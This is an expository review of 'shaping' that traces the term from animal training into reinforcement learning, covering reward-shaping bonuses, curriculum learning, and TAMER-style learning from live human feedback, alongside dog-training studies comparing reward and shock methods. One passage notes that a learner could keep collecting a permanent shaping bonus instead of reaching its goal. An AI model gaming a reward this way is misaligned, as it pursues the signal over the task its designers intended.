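In a task with a limited number of states, a designer can use the potential to set the starting estimates and leave out the bonus. Wiewiora thought the bonus might still be useful where states vary continuously. His result also shows how the bonus can backfire, because starting estimates strongly affect how a learner explores. If they are too low, the learner may take time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal.

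The corridor's potential has this fault. A learner that bumps into the wall in cell 1 stays there and gets a bonus of $0.9 \times (-4) + 4 = 0.4$. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate and happens to try the wall first, it will keep bumping into it. The mat is still the best choice, but the learner will discover this only if it sometimes moves at random. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise stress that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

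Konidaris and Barto had the learner work out its own bonuses. Their program moved a rod around obstacles until its tip, which could sense signals from five beacons, touched a target. After each small practice maze, the program updated how it predicted a place's value from the beacon signals. In a much larger maze, it used these predictions as first estimates for places it had not visited. After a single practice maze, it needed far fewer steps to first reach the target in the large maze than a program without practice. The method combined both senses of shaping, since the easy mazes supplied the bonus for the hard one.

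### The missing trainer and the missing criterion

Laud introduces reward shaping as the natural extension of operant conditioning to machine learning. His example is an experimenter who feeds an animal for approaching a lever instead of waiting for it to press the lever by accident. The formula also rewards partial progress, but it keeps little else of the trainer's role, since Wiewiora showed that value estimates set before learning begins can have the same effect.

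The formula also has no rising criterion like the one in the spin lesson. In the corridor, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns the same bonus on the thousandth run as on the first. The theorem is necessary because an agent could keep collecting such a permanent bonus instead of reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell prevented this by making the bonuses cancel when the agent returns to where it started, whereas a dog trainer prevents it by no longer rewarding the early steps.

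A dog trainer couldn't use the formula, because it subtracts reward for each step back and she can't take back a biscuit the dog has eaten. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) adds that the formula's bonuses are impractical when an animal has to interrupt its behaviour to collect each reward.

One paper can contain both meanings. Luciw and colleagues define shaping much as Skinner did and treat shifting rewards as one of its defining features, but the rewards in their experiment did not shift during training. A simulated robot with four behaviours had to find a rewarded sequence of five, which would come up by chance about once in 1,024 attempts. The shaped robot got a reward for each correct step after the first, and on average it learned much faster than a robot rewarded only at the end.

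Some researchers did let the bonus change. In *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002), Laud and Gerald DeJong observed that earlier bonuses had not varied with experience, and proposed "dynamic shaping", in which the program works out the bonus from its first attempts. When Laud later tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, the shaped walker averaged more than 10 metres after 10,000 attempts and the unshaped one less than 8. The bonus changed because the program's estimate of good walking improved, whereas an animal trainer raises her criterion because the animal can now do more.

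Engineers come closer to a rising criterion when they reward a robot mainly for moving at first and then give more weight to penalties, such as those for wasted effort. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) describes one project that trained a robot this way and another whose researchers added reward terms in three stages and found the method largely ineffective.

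### Staged difficulty under another name

Randløv later published *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000), which dealt with staged difficulty. This approach is now usually called *curriculum learning*, after a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In its common form, a program trains on examples in order of increasing difficulty.

Researchers who study brains and behaviour kept the older word. *Flexible shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) describes shaping as a method in which a teacher breaks a complete task into parts to make it easier to learn. Krueger's thesis, *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (2011), which Dayan supervised, credits the method to Skinner, again with the date 1938. Krueger distinguishes between tightening the requirement within one task, as Eckerman and colleagues did with their pigeons' pecks, and teaching a skill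 that the learner will later need as part of something else.

Krueger tried teaching a task in parts to a neural network with a working memory. The network had to watch a stream of symbols and respond to certain pairs of letters, where the correct pair depended on a digit shown earlier. Teaching the components first cut the learning time substantially, but only if the network set aside fresh memory units for each new stage. Otherwise, new lessons interfered with old ones. Dog trainers seldom have to worry that teaching a half circle will make the dog forget the quarter circle, so a curriculum for a network may need support that one for an animal doesn't.

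In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) give a mathematical account of the benefit of shaping, which they call a form of curriculum learning, citing Skinner. Their simulated student gets a reward only if it makes all $T$ choices in a run correctly, which rarely happens at first. The time it needs to learn one component of the task grows roughly as $2^{T-2}/(T-2)$, so learning takes nearly ten times as long with runs of 12 choices as with runs of 8. Students that mastered the components separately before combining them learned faster and coped better with noise, although they spent most of their training time on the components.

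Lee and colleagues also cite a survey that found only marginal benefits from curricula on standard tests of supervised learning, where a program receives the correct answer for every example. Curricula have had larger effects in reinforcement learning. Selfridge and colleagues' explanation fits this difference, because a program that is given the right answer each time learns something even from its worst attempts.

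The method has also returned to human learners. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes software that teaches people to plan, and cites Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* for the method of successive approximations. A learner with too many options on the screen might take a long time to find a good one by chance, so the tutor starts with a minimal version of the problem and gradually makes it more like the real one.

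### When to raise the difficulty, and when to lower it

Skinner told dog trainers to return to an earlier response when the dog stalled, and Tong and colleagues provide a theory of why this works. In their main simulation, a student has to learn a fixed sequence of actions. An automatic teacher sets how many of the actions the student must get right to earn a reward. As in animal training, the teacher has only the student's successes and failures to go on.

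The obvious teaching strategy is to add one action whenever the simulated student succeeds often enough. This works until an untrained student's chance of getting each action right drops below about 15%, at which point training abruptly breaks down. Suppose the student has mastered five actions and the teacher now requires six. The student performs the first five correctly, fails at the sixth and gets no reward. Its estimate for the fifth action falls, then its estimate for the fourth, and so on back to the start. A quick success reverses the decline, but without one the student goes through extinction and unlearns the whole sequence.

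Tong and colleagues then used a planning program to find a nearly optimal teacher. It repeatedly went back to easier versions before raising the difficulty again, which kept the early actions from fading. They distilled its behaviour into a simple rule:

- If the success rate is high, make the task harder.
- If it is lower but still improving, leave the task alone.
- If it is falling, make the task easier.

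This rule did about as well as the planning program wherever the planner was practical to run. On hard sequences it clearly beat four earlier methods that chose whichever task the student was improving at fastest. It also trained neural networks to follow a scent trail and to find the source of an odour, with a single reward at the end of each task. These students were simulated, so the rule still needs to be tested on animals. But it uses only what a trainer can observe, and it could run on the automated equipment that laboratories already use.

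*MAESTRO* (2025) describes a rule for artificial learners similar to the one Gilchrist and colleagues used to lengthen their puppies' sits. A language model writes the training scenarios, and their difficulty can vary from 0.3 to 1. The system tracks average reward over the last five episodes. It raises the difficulty after two good results but lowers it after one bad result.

The details of a schedule don't always matter. *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems* (2025) compares five schedules for simulated two-legged bodies learning to move, and finds that the choice of schedule had little effect on the most successful curriculum. This agrees with Eckerman and colleagues' result for pigeons. Tong and colleagues' simulations suggest this is because even a crude schedule works when each new step is likely enough to occur by chance.

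A curriculum can also affect which strategy a learner adopts. Neuroscience News reports on networks that learned a waiting and betting task previously given to rats. Researchers first trained the networks on simpler tasks that used the same skills, an approach they called "kindergarten curriculum learning". This preparation improved learning and was critical in getting the networks to adopt strategies like the rats'.

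Machine learning kept two parts of the trainer's method but separated them. Rewarding partial progress kept the name "shaping" and became a fixed bonus, while the progression from easy to hard mostly continued as curriculum learning. Neither usually involved a person watching the learner. By 2010, "shaping" so commonly meant the fixed bonus that Knox and Stone, who did have a person watching, added a footnote to *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* to explain that they meant the word in Skinner's sense.

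## Learning from a person's live feedback: TAMER and the trainer's reaction time

Reward shaping adds a bonus to a task's own reward, which someone has to write down first. Knox and Stone removed that reward. In their problem, a learner passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. A person who knows what counts as doing well watches and occasionally sends a positive or negative number to rate the learner's latest actions. The learner has to find the best policy it can from these numbers alone. Knox and Stone called this the shaping problem in 2009, and later *interactive shaping*.

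The experimenters keep a score to compare learners, but the program never receives it, so a trainer can teach any behaviour she likes, including one that scores badly. Knox's thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), describes a solution as a quantity that, when the program maximises it, generally produces the behaviour the trainer wants. Knox and his colleagues did not choose the obvious candidate, which is the total of all her future approval.

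Knox and Stone drew on animal training. They took their definition of shaping from a psychology textbook, and *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) thanks Michael Domjan for discussions of animal learning. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) treated "clicker training" as another name for all training by human reward. The narrower, positive-only meaning came a year later, and by that definition their own trainers weren't clicker training, because they also had a key for punishment. Knox also tries out his robot-training techniques on his dog, according to Robohub's *Brad Knox*.

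Although they said they used "shaping" in Skinner's sense, their formal problem doesn't include his rising requirement for reward. The trainer's signals only have to correlate with her opinion of recent behaviour, so the requirement rises only if she raises it. Knox, Fasel and Stone conjectured that human trainers would raise it, but they hadn't tested this. Their example is a dog learning to jump and touch a circle on a wall. The trainer at first rewards the dog just for approaching the wall, and later saves the larger rewards for touching the circle.

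### Predict, correct, choose

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) relies on the trainer to think ahead. A checkers program that learns only from the result of each game has to work out which moves lost the game. A person watching can object to a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, because she sees where it leads. If her feedback already takes the consequences into account, the program doesn't need to add up future feedback. It only has to learn how she rates each action in each state and choose the one she rates highest. In reinforcement learning terms, TAMER is myopic, meaning its discount factor is 0.

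At every time step, the program goes through the same loop:

1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the last step. If she has, it compares this with the feedback it had predicted for the action, and moves its prediction part of the way towards the real value.
2. It looks at the new state and predicts her feedback for each available action.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

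Suppose someone trains the learner in the corridor of five cells, where the mat is in cell 5. All predictions start at 0, the trainer's keys send +1 and −1, and each correction closes half the gap. In cell 1 the learner tries going left and bumps into the wall. The trainer presses −1, and the prediction for going left falls to −0.5. The prediction for going right is still 0, so the learner goes right. The trainer presses +1, and that prediction rises to 0.5. The same thing can happen in cells 2, 3 and 4. By the time the learner first steps on the mat, it may already prefer the correct move in every cell, whereas the temporal-difference learner needed four runs before any value reached cell 1.

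Real tasks have too many states for a separate prediction in each, so the program describes a state and action by a list of numbers, or features, $\mathbf{f}$. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}$. When feedback $h$ arrives, the program corrects the weights by

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,(h - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f})\,\mathbf{f}$$

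where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In the puzzle game Tetris, for example, one feature was the change in the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. A trainer who punishes one placement for making a hole lowers the prediction for every other placement that would make one.

The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in each state correctly. A trainer can convey that more easily than a ranking of all the states. When Knox and his colleagues tried predicting feedback from the state alone, the program learned little or nothing.

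TAMER also has no built-in tendency to experiment. Instead, the trainer can punish an action until the program predicts better feedback for another action, which it then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

### What silence means

The 2009 program makes no changes when the trainer doesn't press anything. Knox and Stone reasoned that she may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because she is satisfied. In their 2008 paper, they describe an action that gets no feedback as an unlabelled example rather than one labelled 0.

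The Tetris trainers gave more and more feedback until the third game, then much less, although the games went on lasting about as long. Most had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying that they didn't think they could train the program to play any better. The program didn't count their silence as a score of 0, so it went on playing as they had trained it. If it had, the predicted score for each good placement they let pass would have fallen back towards 0, reducing that placement's lead over the alternatives.

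Withholding the click, which worked in the spin lesson because a dog learns from silence, would have no effect with TAMER. If the program has learned to predict +1 for a quarter turn, it will keep making quarter turns for as long as the trainer stays silent. She has to punish the quarter turn before the program will try anything else. A trainer with only a positive key, as in clicker training by the 2009 definition, couldn't raise her requirement in the usual way.

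### Sharing out a late press

In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, which gave people time to judge each placement. But the 2008 version processed feedback so late that it could repeat a bad move once before the punishment took effect.

In many tasks, the program acts much faster than a person can respond. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The program controlling the car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer has seen something she dislikes and pressed a key, the car has taken several more actions, so a program that applied her feedback to the latest action would nearly always apply it to the wrong one.

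Knox and Stone treat the trainer's delay as uncertain and describe it by a probability distribution, $f$. Each recent step gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. For a step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the share is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

To choose the distribution, Knox and colleagues looked at a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. The distribution of these times rises steeply to a peak and then tails off, so they proposed a gamma distribution, which has this shape. In Mountain Car the program used a simpler distribution, in which all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely and no others are possible. If the trainer presses the button just as a step ends, the credit is divided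 as follows:

| Step | When it took place, before the press | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–150 ms | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |

The shares add up to 1. The program uses them to blend the features of the four steps into one list, predicts the feedback for the blend, and corrects its weights as before. Suppose the four steps have no features in common, all predictions are 0, the correction covers half the gap, and the trainer presses +1. The prediction for the latest step stays at 0, the one for the step before it rises by 0.125, and those for the two earliest steps rise by about 0.19 each.

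At least five-eighths of the credit therefore goes to steps that the trainer didn't mean. Over many presses these errors tend to average out, because the action she likes keeps getting credit while the steps around it vary. The errors also matter less in Mountain Car, because a car that is gaining momentum pushes the same way for many steps in a row, so the other steps that get credit mostly involve the same action in nearly the same place.

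The method assumes that feedback always follows the behaviour, but people sometimes give it in anticipation. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake. She is objecting to what she thinks the dog will do next, not to the staring. They also cite an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people trained a program in a virtual kitchen and could direct a reward at a particular object. Of 18 people, 15 rewarded empty bowls or trays that the program had not yet touched. TAMER would credit such a reward to whatever the program had done half a second earlier. Its designers saw no obvious way to divide feedback between past and intended actions.

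A physical robot adds its own delay. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, the robot Nexi learned five ways of moving in relation to an object that the trainer carried, such as going up to it or turning away from it. The program allowed for human delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. But Nexi needed time to speed up or change direction, so the program could switch to a turn while the trainer still saw the robot moving forward, and it would then assign his feedback to the turn. The researchers made each action last longer, 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still and 2.5 for turning, so that the trainer could see what he was judging. Learning to approach the object took 27 minutes of active training. Knox was the only trainer, so the case study gives little evidence of how other people would manage.

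### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained programs to play Tetris. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The instructions didn't explain how the program learned or which features it used. Each person practised on two programs and then trained a third. By their third game, these final programs were clearing about 66 lines on average.

Knox and Stone found no earlier method that had learned so quickly. The next fastest, from 2004, took 120 games to reach 50 lines. But other methods eventually did far better. One from 2004 cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games of training, and another from 2006 cleared 348,895 after 5,000. Both searched directly for a good policy, and neither had improved at all within its first 100 games.

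The count of three games slightly understates the effort of training TAMER, because it leaves out the practice in which the trainers learned how to teach, though each person needs that practice only once. The low ceiling on performance is harder to interpret. The trainers thought they had taught the program all they could, but Knox and Stone suspected that the limit came from the learning method, which corrected its predictions in steps of constant size and could represent only weighted sums.

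In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three programs for 20 attempts at the hill, the first program as practice. The TAMER programs were compared with two that used Sarsa, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates its action values by temporal-difference errors. One Sarsa program was tuned for the best total after three attempts, and the other for the best total after 20. The TAMER programs did better than the first Sarsa program throughout, and better than the second for five attempts before roughly matching it. Over all 20 attempts, they took less total time than either.

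Programs trained by the best five people consistently beat both Sarsa programs, while those trained by the worst five ended up somewhat behind the better Sarsa program. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

### Bowling from the screen image

The early programs depended on features picked by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network so that people could train a program to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. Warnell told Machine Design that the method is similar to training a dog, although what it takes from dog training came through TAMER.

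Two successive images of the game contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a program to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. So before any person was involved, the researchers trained a network on images from random play to compress each pair to 100 numbers. Only the smaller network that predicts the trainer's feedback had to learn during the session. The program also stored each piece of feedback and reused it. The trainer gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, and the program made an additional correction from its stored feedback every 10 steps.

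The original TAMER and Deep TAMER handle credit differently. Suppose a trainer presses +1 and three steps share the credit as in the Mountain Car example (0.25, 0.375 and 0.375). The program had predicted 1, 2 and 0 for these steps. The original TAMER compares the press with the weighted sum of the predictions, which is exactly 1, so it changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares the press with each prediction separately, so it lowers the 2 and raises the 0.

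Nine people practised for ten minutes and then each trained a program for fifteen. After seven minutes, the programs' average score was higher than the trainers' own, and after fifteen it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine programs bowled better than their trainers, and the other three matched them. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time learned nothing useful in fifteen minutes and still bowled badly after tens of millions of steps. The original TAMER also failed. Warnell and his colleagues attribute this to its simple weighted sum, but their version also assigned credit and reused feedback differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

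The trainers also tended to wait to see how many pins fell before judging a throw, which TAMER's designers hadn't planned for. The pins fell two to four seconds after the ball left the player's hand. The gamma distribution based on Hockley's reaction times gives less than 2% of the credit to anything more than two seconds old, so the throw got almost none. Warnell and colleagues mostly treated all delays from a fraction of a second to four seconds as equally likely, which gives just over half of the credit to delays of two to four seconds. Eight people trained programs with the gamma distribution, and those programs did worse.

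The wide range is a crude fix. At 20 frames per second, it spreads each press over about 75 frames, and only one or two of them contain the throw or the spin that decided the result. The program could still learn because it received hundreds of presses and went over them repeatedly, and because a bowling throw produces its result within a few seconds. A range wide enough to cover a whole game of checkers would credit every move equally, which is the problem that live feedback was meant to avoid.

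### Rating with a mouse

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the keys with a window on the screen. The trainer keeps the mouse pointer in the window and moves it to rate the program continuously, so she can express mild approval as well as strong. Because the program receives a rating at every step, there is no silence to interpret. However, a trainer whose attention wanders presumably keeps giving whatever rating the pointer rests on.

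GUIDE corrects for delay by moving every rating back by a fixed amount, two seconds in a version of Bowling and one second in two maze games, one about finding treasure and the other about chasing an opponent that hides. The researchers chose these figures by trying the tasks themselves. A single figure can't suit every trainer, and this seems to have affected the results. Fifty people trained programs after taking a set of cognitive tests, and those with faster reactions on the tests tended to train programs that were better at chasing the hiding opponent. Zhang and her colleagues suggest that in such a fast game, a quick reaction puts the rating closer to the action it was meant for.

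The program learns from the sum of the person's rating and a coded reward, such as +10 for finding the treasure and −1 for each step. It values future reward almost as highly as immediate reward, with a discount factor of 0.99. Like TAMER, GUIDE has a person watching, but it uses her ratings for reward shaping in the engineers' sense, which wasn't possible in the 2009 problem because there was no coded reward to add them to.

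With ten minutes of human feedback, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 30% higher than that of the same learner without it. GUIDE also did much better than an updated Deep TAMER, but Deep TAMER received no coded reward, so the comparison doesn't show which system makes better use of human feedback. In Bowling, the methods performed about equally.

While the person gives ratings, another network learns to imitate them, and it takes over the rating when she leaves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalyzed the ratings from the same 50 people and found that one person often rated nearly identical moments very differently at different times. Trainers may raise their standards, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. This inconsistency is a weakness in the arrangement, because a network that learns to predict the ratings directly has to fit conflicting ratings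 of similar moments.

Their solution is to compare each rating only with others given at about the same time. They take ten successive ratings, covering five seconds, form all 45 possible pairs, and label each pair with the moment the person rated higher. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns to predict the preferred moment in each pair.

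With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, this method worked better than GUIDE's imitation of the ratings in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the results. Programs trained with this new model did best, and in both maze games they outperformed programs trained with detailed rewards that experts had written by hand. The method can therefore cope with careless trainers, but it needs many people to do so, whereas Skinner needed only one.

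### Three delays

Trainers of dogs and of programs face three different delays, which are easy to confuse because the feedback comes late in each case.

| Delay | With a clicker | With TAMER and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaction:** from the behaviour to the trainer's signal | The trainer practises her timing | The program assigns the signal to earlier steps |
| **Food:** from the click to the reward | The click predicts the food | There is no gap, because the signal is itself the feedback |
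| **Outcome:** from an action to its effects | The trainer judges where a movement is leading | The trainer judges where an action is leading |

The click was meant to make up for the delay in delivering food, which software doesn't have, but it never removed the delay in the trainer's reaction. In Lazarowski's trial with Labradors, an experienced trainer clicked about one second after the correct response, and a dog can't know that the click refers to what it was doing a second ago. A program keeps an exact record of its actions and their times, so it can correct for a slow trainer afterward if its designers have guessed the delay about right.

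The trainer still has to account for the delay between an action and its outcome. The dog trainer already did this when she clicked for a slight turn of the head, because she knew that it could grow into a spin. In Mountain Car, the person has to know that driving away from the goal is sometimes correct. If she rewards only movement towards it, she teaches the car to push against a slope that it can't climb. Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* that people can foresee the delayed result of a behaviour and respond to it immediately. The bowling trainers could have tried this, but they preferred to wait and see what happened to the pins.

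The trainer also has to supply the foresight, which is hard work. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, compare TAMER's short-sighted choices to those of pets and young children, and acknowledge that the trainer has to micromanage the program. She has to tell it which way to turn at each corner, because rewarding it only for arriving isn't enough. GUIDE spares her some of this work by adding a coded reward for arriving, but somebody has to write that reward.

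In 2009 Knox and Stone left open what to do when a trainer can't judge an action soon after it happens, because the behaviour is hidden or its results come much later. One answer is to raise the discount factor, so that the program adds up approval over time and the trainer only has to approve of the outcome. This is risky if the trainer gives approval freely.

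## Praise and punishment: why mostly positive feedback can mislead a machine

Clicker trainers deliberately give approval freely. They reward the behavior they want and don't reward the rest, where another trainer might jerk the leash. Researchers call a training method *reward-based* if it mainly gives or withholds something pleasant, and *aversive-based* if it mainly applies something unpleasant or stops it once the dog complies. Advocates of reward say that it is kinder to the dog and works at least as well. The evidence for the first claim is better, but only the second is obviously relevant to a program learning to play Tetris.

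### What harsh training does to dogs

In *Does training method matter?* (2020), Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues followed 92 pet dogs at seven training schools around Porto. They classified the schools by counting rewards and punishments on video. Aversive techniques included shouting, leash jerks, shocks from a collar, and hanging a dog by its choke collar until it calmed down. Trainers at three schools, with 42 of the dogs, used no aversive techniques. At two others, with 22 dogs, such techniques made up 22% and 37% of the total, and at the last two, with 28 dogs, they made up 76% and 84%.

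The researchers filmed up to 15 minutes of three lessons for each dog. Dogs licked their lips, a common sign of stress, about 56 times per lesson at the most aversive schools, 18 times at the mixed schools and 4 times at the reward-only schools. Dogs at the harsher schools also yawned, crouched and turned away from people more often. After lessons, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose from 0.15 to 0.26 micrograms per decilitre of saliva at the most aversive schools and stayed at 0.13 at the reward-only schools. The cortisol figures come from only 31 dogs because few owners managed to collect a full set of samples.

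To find out whether the effect lasted beyond the lesson, the researchers tested 79 of the dogs in an unfamiliar room. Each dog learned that a bowl on one side always held sausage and a bowl on the other never did. The researchers then put an empty bowl at points in between. They assumed that a dog in a good mood expects food and runs to a doubtful bowl, while an unhappy dog is more "pessimistic" and approaches more slowly. Dogs from the most aversive schools were slower than dogs from the reward-only schools. But they were slower to reach all the bowls, including the one that always held sausage, so they may have been less keen on the food. Casey, Naj-Oleari and colleagues (2021) also found pessimism in dogs whose owners used two or more aversive methods.

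The owners in Porto had chosen the schools themselves, and the groups differed in the dogs' ages and breeds and in whether there were children at home. Vieira de Castro and colleagues adjusted for age and children but had too little information to adjust for breed. The first author, who knew which schools used which methods, also coded about three quarters of the videos for signs of stress. A thirteenfold difference in lip licking is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the study can't prove that the methods caused it. A randomised trial could, but the researchers had ethical objections to assigning dogs to harsh training.

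The equipment seemed to matter less than how often the trainers used it. Dogs at a mostly aversive school that used only choke collars showed more signs of stress than dogs at any other school, including a mixed school that used pinch collars and shock collars. The school with the choke collars was also the only one that rewarded dogs with petting instead of food.

These measurements did not cover how well the dogs learned to sit or come. The closest thing to a test of learning was the first stage of the bowl task, which took the reward-only dogs about 25 trials and the others 29 or 30, but no two groups differed reliably.

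### Coming when called

*Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) measured obedience in 63 dogs whose owners had sought help because the dogs wouldn't come when called or, in most cases, chased sheep and other animals. The dogs were split into three groups of 21. Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers taught the first two groups, using shock collars with one and no shocks with the other. Trainers from an association that opposes shock collars taught the third. Each dog got up to 150 minutes of training over five days. Every dog wore a collar, working or not, so that the people scoring the videos couldn't tell the groups apart.

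| | Shock collar | Same trainers, no shocks | Reward-focused trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Sat at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Never obeyed "come" | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Average time to start coming | 1.35 s | 1.24 s | 1.13 s |
| Average time to sit | 1.67 s | 1.81 s | 1.36 s |

Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the collar fairly well, because they had the same trainers and the researchers assigned the dogs at random. On the measures in the table, the collar made no reliable difference. The reward-focused group obeyed at the first command more often than the other two, but its dogs also had different trainers, who worked in spring instead of a snowy winter, hardly ever tugged the lead and gave food about five times as often. Any of these differences could have produced the advantage. The share of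 commands that dogs never obeyed was about the same in all three groups.

China and colleagues concluded that shock collars are unnecessary for teaching a dog to come and cause unnecessary suffering. Sargisson and McLean (2021) replied in a commentary that the conclusions go well beyond the results. They pointed out, among other things, that the researchers hadn't measured the dogs' behaviour before training began, and that the dogs were already obedient in the first sessions. The dogs also spent about 70% of the time within a metre of the trainer, and a dog that comes promptly from that distance may still run after a sheep. In *Response* (2021), Cooper, Mills and China defended their methods and said they had been careful not to make specific recommendations about legislation.

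Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues (2014) published welfare results for the same 63 dogs in *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs*. These results are less clear than those from Porto. The dogs with shock collars yawned more than the reward-trained dogs and moved suddenly away from the trainer more often. But the reward-trained dogs had higher levels of cortisol in their saliva, the reverse of the Porto finding.

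### Stopping a chase

A trainer can reward a dog for coming or sitting. Teaching it not to chase is harder, because dogs enjoy chasing. Johnson and Wynne (2024) tested this in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, using a strip of plastic that a motor pulled round a field in Florida. Of 30 dogs, 19 chased it consistently, and the researchers randomly assigned these to three groups. The same two trainers worked with all 19, which avoids the main weakness of the British study.

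When a dog in the first group ran up and touched the lure, the trainer said "banana" and shocked the dog. Once the dog stopped charging at the lure, he said "banana" if it crossed a line on the way there, and shocked it only if it kept going. The dogs in the other two groups first spent one session hearing "banana" before each of many treats. After that, when a dog crossed the line, the trainer said the word and dropped a treat in a bowl 23 metres behind it. The lure ran at full speed from the start for one of these groups, while for the other it began stationary and was meant to speed up as the dogs improved.

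Every dog in the shock group stopped chasing within two sessions. On the last day, with no shocks or treats, all six dogs still in this group passed three tests in the same field. Four of the six also passed a fourth test in a new field with a new lure. The eleven dogs trained with food failed every test. Three of them had learned to come back to the bowl while the lure lay still, but they ignored the word as soon as the lure moved.

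Other evidence suggests that punishment can stop a dog quickly. New Zealand requires dogs to have aversion training before they enter kiwi habitats, and trainers shock them for touching stuffed or frozen birds. Johnson and Wynne cite records of nearly 1,200 dogs, of which 89% needed only one shock in their first session. However, these records don't compare punishment with reward, and dogs presumably find it easier to leave a stuffed kiwi alone than a running one.

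The food groups in Florida were unlikely to succeed. A dog that ignored the word got to chase the lure, which rewarded it for failing. The trainers could have stopped the lure whenever a dog reached it, but Johnson and Wynne ruled this out because they wanted to test one principle at a time, and stopping the lure would have been negative punishment. Reward-based trainers routinely use negative punishment, for instance by standing still when a dog pulls on the leash, so the trial compared shock with only half of their methods. Johnson and Wynne also acknowledge that the dogs would ideally have had several days to learn what "banana" meant. They kept the timetable short because collar users say that speed is one of the collar's advantages.

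Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, question whether the training protocols were suitable. They note that the food-trained dogs never learned anything to do instead of chasing. They also dispute the conclusion that shock collars do little harm to welfare, and the study's evidence on this point is weak. All the dogs in the shock group yelped when the trainer shocked them. The researchers saw few other signs of stress, but the dogs moved too fast for anyone to score lip licking or posture, which had shown the largest differences in Porto. Cortisol data came from only two dogs in the shock group. The researchers had also removed two other dogs from that group for receiving more than the 20 shocks that the ethics committee allowed, although their welfare was the most important to assess.

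Timing matters for punishment as well as for the click. In an experiment on laboratory beagles that Johnson and Wynne describe, some dogs got shocks only for moving towards a simulated prey animal and others got them at random. The dogs shocked at random had the largest rise in cortisol, and those that could avoid shocks by leaving the prey alone had the smallest. An owner who times shocks badly is closer to the random condition than an expert trainer is. This may help explain why English owners whose dogs had recall and chasing problems reported more success with reward than with shock collars in a survey by Blackwell, Bolster and colleagues, *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs* (2012).

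According to *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, studies that directly compare reward and punishment have consistently found reward to be at least as effective and less distressing, with Johnson and Wynne's as the notable exception. The article also warns that much of this research is correlational. The American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior recommends training dogs with reward alone. Welfare can justify that advice even though reward probably isn't faster at everything. For a dog about to run into traffic, speed might matter more than avoiding a few painful shocks, but that is more a question of ethics than of learning.

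### People praise programs too

People training a Tetris program reward it more often than they punish it, even though it has no feelings to hurt. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen experiment, 69.8% of all signals were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the program performed worst, 16 of the 18 people rewarded it more often than they punished it.

Some of those signals, such as the rewards for bowls the program had not yet touched, were apparently meant to suggest what to do next rather than to praise. A learner that treats every reward as feedback on its last action will misread them.

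Thomaz and Breazeal responded by changing the learner to fit how people were training it. They let trainers advise the program on its actions as well as reward it, so trainers no longer had to use rewards to make suggestions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program had already learned faster with human reward added to its coded reward, and that the advice improved its performance further.

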